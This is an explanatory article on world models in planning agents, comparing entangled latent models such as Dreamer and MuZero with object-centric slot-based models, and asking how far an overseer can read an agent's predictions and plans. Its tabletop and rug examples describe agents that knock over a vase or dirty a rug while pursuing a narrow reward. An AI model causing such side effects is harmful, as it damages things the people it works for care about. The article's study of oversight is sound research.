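# Object-centric and entangled world models in planning agents: performance and oversight

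## What is a world model, and what would an overseer want from it?

A world model is a learned model of an agent's surroundings. Given the current situation and an action, it predicts the next situation and usually the reward. Most research on world models belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Trial and error is slow. For example, a robot-hand controller from OpenAI needed 100 years of simulated practice to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). An agent with a world model can do part of its practice inside the model.

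A second reason to care about world models is oversight. If an agent predicts the consequences of its actions before it acts, an overseer might be able to look at those predictions too. The overseer is the person who has to decide whether to let the agent go ahead.

### A gripper, a cube and a vase

In a simple example, a table has positions 0 to 5 along a line, with a gripper at 1, a cube at 2 and a vase at 4. A *state* describes the situation at one moment, here with the three numbers (1, 2, 4). An *action* is something the agent can do. This agent can either wait, which changes nothing, or push right, which moves the gripper and whatever it touches, directly or through another object, one position to the right. Things touch when they are on neighbouring positions. The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each action, here 1 when the cube reaches position 5 and 0 otherwise.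 The episode ends once the agent receives a reward of 1.

Three pushes are enough:

| | Gripper | Cube | Vase | Reward | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 4 | | |
| Push 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | The gripper touches the cube. Position 3 is empty, so nothing touches the vase. |
| Push 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | The gripper touches the cube and the cube touches the vase, so all three move. |
| Push 3 | 4 | 5 | off the table | 1 | All three move again. The cube arrives and the vase falls. |

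A *policy* is the part of the agent that maps a state to an action, such as "always push". A *value function* estimates how much future reward a state will bring. Agents usually give later reward less weight by multiplying it by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9 and the policy "always push", the starting state is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81, the state after one push 0.9, and the state after two pushes 1, and the vase affects none of these values.

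The example follows a well-known one in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Amodei, Olah and colleagues imagined a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. They concluded that "it will probably knock over the vase". A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about all the others. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned a similar idea into a small test environment, where the quickest path to the goal pushes a box into a spot from which the agent cannot retrieve it, while a longer path keeps the move reversible. The table example has no such alternative, because the cube cannot get to 5 while the vase is still standing in front of it.

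A designer can subtract reward for breaking a vase if they think of it in time. But Amodei and colleagues point out that a real room contains many other things an agent could damage, including the electrical sockets and the paint on the walls, and nobody can list them all. Inspecting the agent's predictions is attractive because a person may recognise a bad outcome on seeing it, even if they hadn't thought to forbid it.

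### Transitions and imagined rollouts

The transition model, written p(next state | state, action), gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. On this table the outcome is certain, so p((2, 3, 4) | (1, 2, 4), push) = 1. If the gripper slipped one time in ten, the model would assign probability 0.9 to (2, 3, 4) and 0.1 to staying at (1, 2, 4).

A world model is a learned approximation of that rule, usually with a reward predictor attached. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) names three properties that set a world model apart from other predictive models: its predictions depend on the action, it can take its own output as the next input and so run for many steps, and its predictions serve some decision. The second property makes an *imagined rollout* possible. The rollout starts from a state. The policy chooses an action, the model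 predicts the next state and reward, the rollout records both, and the process repeats up to some horizon. With an accurate model and the policy "always push", the rollout from (1, 2, 4) matches the table above, except that the gripper has not moved yet.

Each step builds on the one before, so mistakes accumulate. Suppose the model wrongly leaves the vase at position 4 on the second push. The cube and the vase now occupy the same position, and every later prediction starts from an impossible situation.

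Real agents usually receive camera images rather than anything as tidy as (1, 2, 4). An encoder compresses the images into a *latent state*, the numbers the model uses internally to represent the situation, and the transition model then works on those numbers. Some models also have a decoder, which turns a latent state back into an image. Zidan and colleagues class the decoder as optional, which is true for performance, since strong agents exist without one. But a decoder makes a large difference to an overseer, because without one an imagined rollout is a list of long vectors with no picture to look at.

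A world model only has to contain what is useful for prediction and control, which may be much less than what a person cares about. If we delete the vase from the example, the model runs (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 4), (4, 5), with rewards 0, 0 and 1, and every reward prediction is correct. An engineer who graded this model on how well it predicts reward, or on how well the agent performs with it, would find no fault.

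### The overseer's two questions

An overseer wants to know what the agent predicts will happen and what it intends to do. Here, "intends" refers only to the actions the agent is set to take and the outcome for which it selected them, so the term requires no theory of machine minds.

The answers can differ. An agent may plan to wait while its model correctly predicts that three pushes would destroy the vase. Or it may plan to push three times using a model that doesn't include the vase. *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021) describes a case of the second kind, in which an agent has to push a box to a goal quickly. Its model covers everything the task requires, but the designers overlooked what the box does to a rug on the way, so the agent dirties the rug without having predicted it.

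Reading the agent's predictions helps much more with a gap in the reward, which is all the vase story needs, than with a gap in the model, as in the rug case. If the model tracks the vase, the rollout shows it falling, and an overseer who can read the rollout will see the problem. But the rollout looks fine if the model leaves out the rug, so the overseer would have to notice that something is missing. That is harder, and almost impossible unless it is clear what the model contains.

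Researchers have mostly built tests for the question about prediction. *RolloutFaith* (2026), a paper on auditing visual world models, sorts existing evaluations by what they examine: whether the internal state encodes facts about the environment, whether the output stays consistent when something disappears from view and comes back, whether the predicted states reflect the commanded action, and whether an intervention has the same effect in the model as in reality. A model could pass all of these tests and the overseer would still not know which action the agent will take next, because that depends on how the agent uses the model.

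### Two kinds of planning

Agents use a world model in two main ways. In *decision-time planning*, the agent searches over possible futures each time it chooses an action. In *background planning*, it trains a policy or value function on imagined rollouts, then uses what it has trained to act without searching.

In the tabletop example, a decision-time planner that looks three steps ahead has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sequences of pushes and waits to compare. Push, push, push scores 0.81. The other seven score 0 because the cube doesn't arrive within three steps in any of them. The agent makes the first push, observes the result, and searches again from the new state. Before the gripper moves, the computer's memory already holds the chosen sequence, the states it should lead to, the alternatives and all the scores. An overseer who can read these learns that the agent is heading for a state in which the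 vase is gone, and that it prefers this state by 0.81 to 0. Two pushes remain before any damage occurs. However, Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that such agents usually discard the search results once they have selected an action, so somebody has to save them.

Only decision-time planning leaves a plan that a person can inspect when the agent acts. A background planner simulates actions earlier, during training, from many states that often have no particular relation to the present one. When it meets (1, 2, 4), the policy returns only "push", and no second or third push exists anywhere in the agent at that moment. An overseer can still run the policy forward inside the model, and the result may well be a good forecast, but the agent did not use that computation to choose its push.

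Even then, the plan covers only the steps the planner searches. Most planners stop at some depth and use the value function to estimate the rewards beyond it. With the values worked out earlier, a planner that looks one step ahead scores pushing at 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and waiting at 0 + 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. The agent pushes for the same eventual reason as before, but the falling vase does not appear in the search, because the single value 0.9 summarizes everything after the first step. The agent also plans again after every step, so it may change course.

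An agent without a separate world model may still plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the field's usual definition of decision-time planning requires an explicit world model, and uses a looser definition that does not. If an agent plans in this looser sense inside one large network, an overseer has no search tree to inspect.

The main drawback of decision-time planning, the inspectable kind, is speed. Murphy describes it as much slower because the agent has to search at every step. In return, the agent can take on a new reward without retraining. If we add a penalty of 2 for losing the vase, and the model includes the vase, then "push, push, push" scores 0.81 × (1 − 2) = −0.81 and the agent chooses to wait the next time it searches. A policy from background planning keeps pushing until someone retrains it. Alver and Precup found that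 decision-time planning earned less reward than background planning in the classical versions of both, which store their models and values in tables. In the modern versions, decision-time planning did as well or better, both in ordinary learning and when the task changed. Alver and Precup call their experiments illustrative, and the result may not extend to every domain, but it gives no reason to assume that an agent with a readable plan must be weaker.

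### What form the model takes

The overseer can read a plan only if its states are readable, which depends on how the world model is built. Four terms describe the possibilities.

An *entangled* model, also called holistic or monolithic, has a latent state with no part reserved for any particular object. For the table, the state might be 32 numbers, with the vase's position spread across a dozen of them and the cube's position across some of the same dozen. An *object-centric* model has a set of separate vectors, or slots, each of which should hold one object, so the gripper, the cube and the vase would ideally each have their own. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, draws the same contrast between "a single monolithic vector" and a state made of persistent parts, and suggests that the parts may be easier to intervene on and reason about.

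A *causal* model specifies which variables directly affect which others, so a person can change one and follow the effects. A *legible* model has states and transitions that a person can read without first training another tool to decode them.

These terms describe different properties of a model, not increasing degrees of transparency. "Entangled" and "object-centric" describe how the designer divides up the state, "causal" describes the relationships the model represents, and "legible" describes whether a person can follow it. An object-centric model of the table could consist of three vectors of 64 numbers each, and a person looking at them might be unable to tell which vector represents the vase, let alone whether the vase is about to fall. A model could also contain correct causal links between learned variables that nobody has been able to name.

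Legibility without causal content is easier to overlook, because readers feel they understand a model they can read. The table of pushes near the start of this section is legible, but with its last column covered, it fits two explanations of why the vase moved on the second push. One is that the cube touched it. The other is that the vase moves whenever the gripper pushes from position 2 or beyond. If the cube were removed and the gripper pushed from position 2 with the vase at 4, the vase would stay where it is under the first explanation, since position 3 is empty, but move to 5 under the second. A model trained only on the original three pushes could have learned either one. Kim states the general result, which is standard in the theory of causal inference, that accurate prediction of observed transitions does not determine what would happen under a different action unless the modeller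 adds interventions or further assumptions.

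## How do entangled latent world models predict?

An entangled model reserves no part of its state for the vase, but the vase may still be in there. Suppose an encoder turns the positions of the gripper, cube and vase (g, c and v) into three mixed numbers: z1 = g + c + v, z2 = g − c and z3 = c − 2v. The first two pushes then look like this:

| | Gripper, cube, vase | z1 | z2 | z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
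| Start | 1, 2, 4 | 7 | −1 | −6 |
| Push 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 9 | −1 | −5 |
| Push 2 | 3, 4, 5 | 12 | −1 | −6 |

The last three columns are hard to follow on their own. The vase stays still on the first push, yet both of the mixed numbers that depend on its position change. After the second push, z3 is back at −6, although the cube and the vase have both moved since the start. The mixing still loses no information, and the vase's position can be recovered as v = (z1 − z2 − 2 × z3)/5. This gives (7 + 1 + 12)/5 = 4 at the start and (12 + 1 + 12)/5 = 5 after two pushes. A transition model can also work directly on the mixed numbers. A push that moves only the gripper and the cube adds (2, 0, 1) to them, and a push that moves all three objects adds (3, 0, −1).

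Real latent states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the mixing is rarely this simple, so nobody can write down the recovery formula by hand. Researchers train a *probe*, a small model that estimates a named quantity from the latent state. A probe can find the vase only if the latent state retains information about it, and world model designs differ a lot in how strongly their training encourages this.

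### Dreamer

DreamerV3 is the best-known agent that learns from outcomes its own world model predicts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes that world model as a recurrent state-space model. Its latent state consists of a deterministic memory, which carries information forward from earlier steps, and a categorical code, a set of variables that each take one of a fixed number of values. In the version with 200 million parameters, the memory has 8,192 units and each variable in the code has 64 possible values. The agent samples the code from a probability distribution, so the model can represent more than one possible outcome.

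Each time step goes as follows:

1. A recurrent network computes the new memory from the old memory, the old code and the last action.
2. A dynamics predictor looks only at the new memory and assigns probabilities to the values of the new code. These probabilities are the *prior*, the forecast before the new image arrives.
3. An encoder combines the memory with the new image and produces its own probabilities, the *posterior*. The agent samples the code from these.
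4. From the memory and the code together, other networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues, and a decoder reconstructs the image.

The terms prior and posterior follow *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024), which builds on DreamerV3. An imagined rollout has no new image, so the model skips the third step and samples the code from the prior.

Training minimises three losses. The prediction loss measures errors in the reconstructed image, the reward and the continuation signal. The dynamics loss measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the posterior and the prior, and trains the predictor to reduce it. The representation loss measures the same divergence but trains the encoder, so that its codes become easier to predict. The representation loss has a weight of 0.1, and the other two each have a weight of 1.

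Suppose the code had a single variable, the vase's position, and the image after the second push showed the vase at 5. If the prior had given position 5 a probability of 0.9, the divergence would be ln(1/0.9), or about 0.1 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the prior had given it 0.1, the divergence would be ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Dreamer stops correcting divergences below 1 nat, so it would correct only the second. Without this threshold, training might settle on codes that are easy to predict because they contain too little about the image.

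The reconstruction term should keep the vase in the state, though this isn't guaranteed. *MuDreamer* (2024) points out that the decoder can only rebuild the image if all the information about it passes through the model's hidden state. The image has to include the vase even if the vase never affects the reward. But an object that covers few pixels contributes little to the reconstruction error, so a model with limited capacity can blur it.

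Dreamer's performance also depends mainly on the reconstruction term. Hafner and colleagues found this on 14 tasks by blocking either the reconstruction signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the latent state.

The agent then learns its policy inside the model. Starting from states in its stored experience, the policy picks actions and the model predicts 15 steps ahead. A value function, which the Dreamer papers call the critic, accounts for everything after that. While the episode continues, the estimated return at step t is

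R(t) = r(t) + γ × [(1 − λ) × V(t) + λ × R(t+1)],

where r is the predicted reward, V is the critic's estimate, γ = 0.997 is the discount factor and λ = 0.95 sets how far the estimate relies on the rest of the rollout rather than on the critic. At the last imagined step the return is simply the critic's estimate. Training makes an action more likely if its return beat the critic's expectation and less likely if it fell short. A small bonus for randomness keeps the policy exploring.

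DreamerV3 is a background planner: it uses model rollouts to train its policy, then acts by sampling from that policy "without lookahead planning". In the video game Minecraft it takes 20 actions per second, so a 15-step rollout covers three quarters of a second, while an experienced human player needs about 20 minutes to get a diamond. An overseer who decoded every training rollout would see only clips of less than a second, none containing anything like a plan for reaching diamonds. The model can make longer forecasts, predicting 45 frames from five real ones and a list of actions.

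DreamerV3 used one configuration for more than 150 tasks and was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data. Every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained in Minecraft found at least one diamond, but by the end of training the agents still found diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes.

### MuZero and TD-MPC2

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduces MuZero, which consists of three networks. The first turns recent observations into a hidden state, the second takes a hidden state and an action and returns a reward and the next hidden state, and the third predicts a policy and a value from a hidden state. Training runs the model five steps forward along real action sequences and corrects its errors in reward, value and policy. MuZero has no decoder, and nothing requires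 the hidden state to match the true state of the environment or to contain enough information to reconstruct the image.

MuZero plans at decision time with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences. Each simulation follows a promising branch, adds one predicted state at its end, and updates the scores along that branch. The agent then tends to choose the action that the search visited most. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that had the rules built in, at Go, chess and shogi. On Atari, more search brought only modest gains, and the policy network performed well by itself.

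In the tabletop example, an overseer reading MuZero's search tree would see that "push, push, push" scores 0.81 and waiting scores less, but not what the pushes do, because each state in the tree is a block of numbers whose only purpose is to predict rewards, values and policies.

TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023), designed for robot-like continuous control, also lacks a decoder, but it adds a third loss term to those for reward and value. This term compares the predicted next latent state with the one the encoder computes from the real next observation. It makes the latent state predictable but doesn't make it complete, because it doesn't penalize an encoder for ignoring the vase.

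The standard version of TD-MPC2 has a latent state of 512 numbers, according to *Dream-MPC* (2026). To choose an action, TD-MPC2 samples many short action sequences around a current best guess and runs each through the model. It scores each sequence by its predicted rewards plus the value of its final state, moves the guess towards the higher-scoring sequences, and repeats. Then it takes the first action and plans again. Some of the candidate sequences come from a learned policy, which speeds up the search.

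Hansen and colleagues argue that predicting raw observations far ahead is difficult and doesn't necessarily improve control. Across 104 tasks, with one set of hyperparameters, TD-MPC2 beat DreamerV3 and the other agents they compared it with. So strong agents don't generally need reconstruction, although Dreamer does. But accurate reward predictions are weak evidence that a model predicts anything else well. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) reports small reward errors in released TD-MPC2 models even where predictions of other task variables were poor.

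### Value equivalence

There is a theoretical reason why a model can leave things out and still plan perfectly. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the basic calculation that planners repeat, the Bellman update. For a policy π and a function V that gives each state a number, the update at state s is the expected value of

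reward + γ × V(next state),

when π picks the action and the model supplies the reward and next state. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets, at every state. A planner that only ever uses those policies and functions cannot tell the models apart.

A model of the table in which the vase never moves is wrong, but it can give the same values as the true model. In state (2, 3, 4), a push leads to (3, 4, 5) in the true model and to the impossible (3, 4, 4) in the wrong one. The value function for "always push", with γ = 0.9, depends only on the gripper and the cube and assigns 1 to both resulting states. Both models therefore give the push a value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The same holds for any policy and any function that ignores the vase.

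If we add a function that returns the vase's position, the true model gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 and the wrong one gives 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the models are no longer equivalent. Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, adding policies or functions can shrink the set of equivalent models but never enlarge it. With all policies and all functions, only the true model is left, provided the learner can represent it.

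A few functions still leave a lot of freedom, however. Suppose an environment has 100 states and 2 actions, and the rewards are known. The transition probabilities then have 99 × 100 × 2 = 19,800 degrees of freedom. For m independent policies and k independent functions, Grimm and colleagues give an upper bound of 100 × (200 − m × k) on the remaining degrees of freedom. With 2 policies and 10 functions, the bound is 18,000.

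This freedom is useful to engineers. In small test environments, Grimm and colleagues found that models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models trained to predict transitions as accurately as possible, especially when the models had little capacity. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) describes the advantage as the ability to ignore aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. Those aspects may include things an overseer cares about, such as the vase.

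If the latent state keeps only g and c, no probe can recover the vase's position from it. The starting states (1, 2, 4) and (1, 2, 5) then produce identical latent states, so a probe cannot answer 4 for one and 5 for the other. It could guess correctly if the vase always stood at 4 in the training data, but it would have learned the position from that data rather than from the latent state. The designer also cannot fix the agent by adding a penalty for losing the vase, because the planner cannot predict when the penalty applies.

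A value-equivalent model can leave out the vase, but it doesn't have to. A large network may keep irrelevant details because nothing in training removes them. Grimm and colleagues also suggest that MuZero trains on enough different policies and functions to nearly cover what planning in complex environments requires, so its states may hold more than the bare minimum. People have to test whether a particular model has kept a particular object.

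### Tokens, diffusion and joint embeddings

Other entangled models predict differently. IRIS turns each image into a short series of discrete tokens, and a transformer predicts the next image's tokens one at a time, much as a language model predicts words. STORM is closer to Dreamer, but it replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, according to *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024). DIAMOND uses diffusion. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in a few steps to produce the next frame, guided by recent frames and actions. All three are used to train a policy inside the model, so they belong to background planning.

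Entangled latent world models store the situation in different places. *RolloutFaith* edited the internal activations of three models during a rollout, then reset individual components to see which carried the change forward. The newest generated frame carried it in DIAMOND, the recurrent memory in DreamerV3, and both in STORM. A person can look at DIAMOND's frames directly, which is an advantage over a vector. But the model works from only a few recent frames, so an object drops out of its state if it stays out of sight for longer than those frames cover.

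Joint-embedding models predict the encoder's output for the next image rather than the image itself. Such a model can collapse, meaning that its encoder maps every image to the same vector, which makes its predictions perfect but useless. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with only two loss terms. One is the squared error of the predicted embedding. The other keeps the embeddings spread out by projecting them onto 1,024 random directions and penalising departures from a bell curve along each direction. The model learns from recorded images and actions, without rewards or image reconstruction. It has 15 million parameters and a latent state of 192 numbers.

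LeWorldModel plans at decision time. It encodes the current image and an image of the goal, then searches many action sequences for those whose final predicted state has the smallest squared distance to the encoded goal. After carrying out the first few actions, it plans again. Computing a full plan takes less than a second and is up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, a similar model that relies on a large pretrained image encoder. LeWorldModel did better than DINO-WM on two of four simulated tasks and worse on the other two, including the simplest.

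A goal picture covers everything in view, so the vase's position can affect the distance to the goal even though nobody wrote a reward for it. With the mixed numbers from the start of this section, a vase one position away from the goal adds 1² + 2² = 5 to the squared distance, a misplaced cube adds 3 and a misplaced gripper adds 2. Nobody chose these priorities; they depend on the encoding, and a different one would change them.

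### The largest models in late 2026

The biggest world models are far larger than these, but many do not plan. *世界模型* (2026), an overview in the Chinese science newspaper 科技日报, reports that in June 2026 the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her company World Labs proposed sorting world models by what they output. Renderers output pixels, simulators output geometry and physical states, and planners output actions.

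Google DeepMind's Genie 4, released on 27 October 2026, comes from a line of models that generate interactive environments, in which a person or a separate agent has to choose the actions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that its predecessor, Genie 3, still had trouble with the precise physics of objects, which limited its use for training agents.

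Their own model, Dreamer 4, does train an agent, again by background planning. A tokenizer compresses video frames, a transformer predicts the compressed frames with a fast form of diffusion, and a policy then learns from imagined rollouts. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft purely from recorded play, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The policy can use the transformer's representation of the world, but the transformer cannot use the agent's task when predicting the world, and it stays fixed while the policy learns from imagined rollouts. This matters for oversight because practising a task cannot bias the predictions in the agent's favour.

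Most of the large models that plan at decision time belong to the joint-embedding family. The best known of these for robot planning is Meta's V-JEPA 2, which was trained on large amounts of video. *UniJEPA* (2026) reports planning success of 71.2% for V-JEPA 2, 74.6% for DINO-WM, 68.9% for the much smaller LeWorldModel and 75.8% for UniJEPA itself, so size alone helps little here. In October 2026 AMI Labs, chaired by Yann LeCun, released H-JEPA, which predicts at several levels. 科技日报 reports that H-JEPA raised planning success in simulated mazes from 18% to 73%.

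Faster planning can leave an overseer with less to inspect. *Fast-JEPA* (Chen, 2026) reports 96.5% average success on four simulated tasks, with planning 2.41 times as fast as an earlier method. The method is faster partly because, while refining a plan, it predicts the outcome of a whole action sequence directly instead of step by step. On the tabletop, such a prediction could show an overseer that the vase is gone at the end, but it would include no intermediate states to show how that happened.

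Some new robot models combine forecasting and acting. Runway's 27-billion-parameter Praxis-1 predicts video and actions together, according to *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026). VPP2, from the Chinese company Robotera, first predicts how the scene will change and then derives the actions from that prediction, according to *Le modèle d'action du monde VPP2 de Robotera domine RoboDojo* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026). Both sources are AI-written news summaries. Neither method requires a search over alternatives. An overseer could watch the predicted video before the robot moves, but it might be the only future the model generated, with no rejected options or scores to compare it with.

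## How do object-centric world models divide a scene?

If every object has its own slot, the vase should stay in the latent state even if no reward depends on it. In 2008 Carlos Diuk, Andre Cohen and Michael Littman proposed object-oriented Markov decision processes, which describe a state as a list of objects with attributes, much like the (1, 2, 4) of the tabletop example. A person had to define those objects, whereas C-SWM and OP3, two models from around 2020, learned them from images. According to Zidan and colleagues, C-SWM used a graph neural network, which passes information between objects, to predict how they change.

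Finding the objects is the hard part, because a camera image is a grid of coloured pixels and nothing in it marks where a cube ends and the table under it begins. If the model puts that boundary in the wrong place, the error carries into everything it predicts afterwards.

### Slot Attention

Many object-centric agents find objects with Slot Attention or a later variant of it. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced it as a module that sits on top of an ordinary image network. The image network turns the picture into a list of feature vectors, each describing one small region. Slot Attention then sorts these features into a fixed number of slots. The slots start as random vectors, and the module improves them over several rounds, three in the original training. Each round has four steps:

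1. **Score.** The module compares every feature x(i) with every slot s(j): M(i, j) = k(x(i)) · q(s(j)) / √D. Here k and q are learned linear maps that turn features and slots into vectors of the same length D.
2. **Share.** A softmax over the slots turns the scores into shares: A(i, j) = exp M(i, j) / Σ exp M(i, l), where the sum runs over all slots l. The shares of each feature add up to 1.
3. **Average.** The module divides each share by the slot's total over all features, which gives weights W(i, j). Each slot then receives the weighted mean of the features, u(j) = Σ W(i, j) × v(x(i)), where v is a third learned map.
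4. **Update.** A small recurrent network combines this mean with the old slot vector to produce the new one.

Suppose there are two slots and three features, which come from the cube, the vase and a shadow between them:

| Feature | Scores (slot 1, slot 2) | Share of slot 1 | Share of slot 2 | Weight in slot 1 | Weight in slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 2, 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.08 |
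| Vase | 0, 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Shadow | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The cube's share for slot 1 is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88. Slot 1's three shares add up to 1.5, and dividing 0.88 by 1.5 gives the weight of 0.59.

Slot 1 now contains mostly the cube and slot 2 mostly the vase. If each feature carried only its position, 2 for the cube, 4 for the vase and 3 for the shadow, slot 1 would receive 0.59 × 2 + 0.08 × 4 + 0.33 × 3 = 2.49 and slot 2 would receive 3.51. Each value is about half a position away from that of the slot's main object. The cube's slot also contains a little information about the vase. This is a small case of leakage, in which part of the state contains information that its label does not mention. Further rounds usually separate the objects better. Locatello and colleagues saw parts of several objects mixed in one slot after the first round, and mostly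 separate objects from the second round on.

The softmax over slots makes the slots compete: if slot 1 gets a larger share of the cube, slot 2 gets a smaller one. Ordinary attention applies the softmax over the features instead, so one slot's weights don't affect another's. When Locatello and colleagues tried that version, results got much worse on both of their tasks.

None of these steps defines an object, so the grouping depends on the task used to train the module. In the version that needs no labels, a decoder turns each slot into an image and a mask that marks which pixels the slot accounts for. The masked images together form a full image, and training reduces the difference between it and the real one. This often leads to one object per slot, but as Locatello and colleagues put it, Slot Attention "does not know about objects per-se". It may equally group pixels by colour or region.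 On a dataset of simple block shapes, one run in five divided the images into stripes. That run had a much higher reconstruction error, so it was easy to spot.

All slots start from the same random distribution, so any slot can hold any object, and a user can add slots after training. A model trained with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects still worked with eleven slots on scenes of up to ten. The drawback is that the slots come out in random order, so "slot 2" may be the vase in one image and the cube in the next.

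### SOLD: predicting each slot forward

A world model also has to predict where the objects go. In *SOLD*, Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2024) built an agent that does this from camera images of a robot arm and coloured blocks. Its encoder, SAVi, is a version of Slot Attention for video. SAVi starts each new frame from the previous frame's slots rather than from random vectors, so each slot tends to keep the same object.

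A transformer then predicts the next set of slots from the past slots and actions, using two kinds of attention. In temporal attention, a slot draws only on its own past. In relational attention, it draws on all the slots at the same time step. Predicting the result of the second push on the tabletop requires relational attention. The vase has stood at 4 until then, so nothing in its own history suggests that it is about to move to 5. The model has to use the other slots, which show the cube next to the vase and the gripper behind the cube.

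During training, the model receives a few real frames and then predicts several steps from its own output, so that it learns to cope with its own errors. The loss at each step is the sum of two squared errors, one between the predicted slots and the slots that SAVi extracts from the real frame, and the other between the predicted image and the real one. In one demonstration, the model received a single real frame and predicted the next 50, and the robot and the blocks were still in separate slots at the end. Modelling interactions takes more computation as objects are added, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of objects, from 3 pairs for 3 objects to 45 pairs for 10.

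The policy, the value function and the reward predictor must each produce a single output from a set of slots. SOLD adds a vector, called an output token, that gathers information from the current and earlier slots, with a built-in bias toward recent ones. A small network turns the result into an action or a number. Mosbach and colleagues plotted how much weight the policy's token gave to each slot in a task where the robot pushes a block to a marked goal. Most of the weight went to the robot and the block it had to push, and little went to the distractors. When the goal marker was hidden, the token drew on the last frame that showed it, 15 steps earlier.

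SOLD trains its policy on 15-step imagined rollouts, as Dreamer does, so it is a background planner and leaves no plan to inspect. But an overseer can decode a SOLD rollout one slot at a time and follow a single predicted object, such as a vase, whereas Dreamer's decoder can only produce the whole image.

### Objects from a segmenter, objects as particles

*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) presents OC-STORM, a system for video games. Slot Attention has to discover objects by itself, but in OC-STORM a person marks the important ones in 6 to 12 frames. An existing segmentation network then tracks these objects through the game and returns one vector for each, with 2,048 numbers if the network is Cutie or 256 if it is SAM2. The person also sets the number of objects, such as three for Pong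 (two paddles and a ball). The segmentation network stays frozen while the system learns to play.

Object-centric design is meant to keep a world model from losing small objects when it reconstructs pixels. In the game *Hollow Knight*, an entangled STORM model reconstructed the large background accurately but lost the player and the enemy boss, the two things that matter most in a fight.

OC-STORM keeps a latent for the whole image alongside its object vectors. It compresses each object into 16 variables with 16 possible values each, and a small copy of the full image into 32 variables with 32 possible values each. A transformer lets all of these exchange information at each time step and follows each one through time. Zhang and colleagues found they could not drop the whole-image latent, because object vectors are poor at describing walls, boundaries and open space. The segmenters were mainly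 developed to track one object at a time and may confuse two identical ones.

An overseer knows what each of OC-STORM's object vectors is meant to represent, because a person chose the object it should follow. But the vectors cover only the objects that person thought of. If nobody marks a vase, the model can represent it only in the whole-image latent, which is entangled. Listing in advance everything a robot should not break is difficult for the same reason.

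A different approach gives fixed meanings to some of the numbers in each object's vector. DLPWM (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025, *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning*) represents a scene as a set of latent particles. Each particle has separate entries for its position in the image, depth, scale and transparency, plus a vector for its appearance. DLPWM learns these from pixels without labels. A dynamics model predicts how the particles will change given the agent's actions, and an aggregator combines information across particles for the reward predictor, the policy and the value function.

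A particle stores the vase's position in a separate entry, so a person could watch the vase move from 4 to 5 without training a probe, whereas a slot may spread the position over many numbers. But the information that identifies the object as a vase is in the particle's appearance vector, which is as hard to read as any other vector. Other objects can also affect a separate entry. Ferraro and colleagues saw an object's entries change when the robot arm merely came close to it.

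### Weighting objects by relevance

A scene may contain many objects that are irrelevant to the next action. Two agents learn a relevance score for each slot and use it to direct the attention of the policy and the value function. The method comes from STICA, which Nishimoto and Matsubara (2026) introduced in *Object-Centric World Models for Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*.

STICA finds objects with Slot Attention and learns its encoder, world model and policy together, without pretraining. One extra learned vector, the same for every frame, represents the static background so that the slots can represent things that change. A transformer predicts future slots from earlier slots and the agent's past actions and rewards.

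Inside STICA's policy and value networks, a small network gives each slot a relevance score p between 0 and 1. As in SOLD, an output token gathers information from the slots. STICA multiplies the token's attention to slot j by p(j), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the token would normally give 0.2 of its attention to itself, 0.4 to the cube and 0.4 to the vase, and the scores are 0.9 for the cube and 0.1 for the vase. Multiplying by the scores reduces the cube's share to 0.36 and the vase's to 0.04, while the token's attention to itself stays at 0.2. After rescaling, the cube gets 0.60 and the vase 0.07. The slots also exchange information with each other, and for slots i and j the multiplier is p(i) × p(j) + (1 − p(i)) × (1 − p(j)). It is large when both slots are relevant or both are irrelevant, so little information passes between relevant and irrelevant slots.

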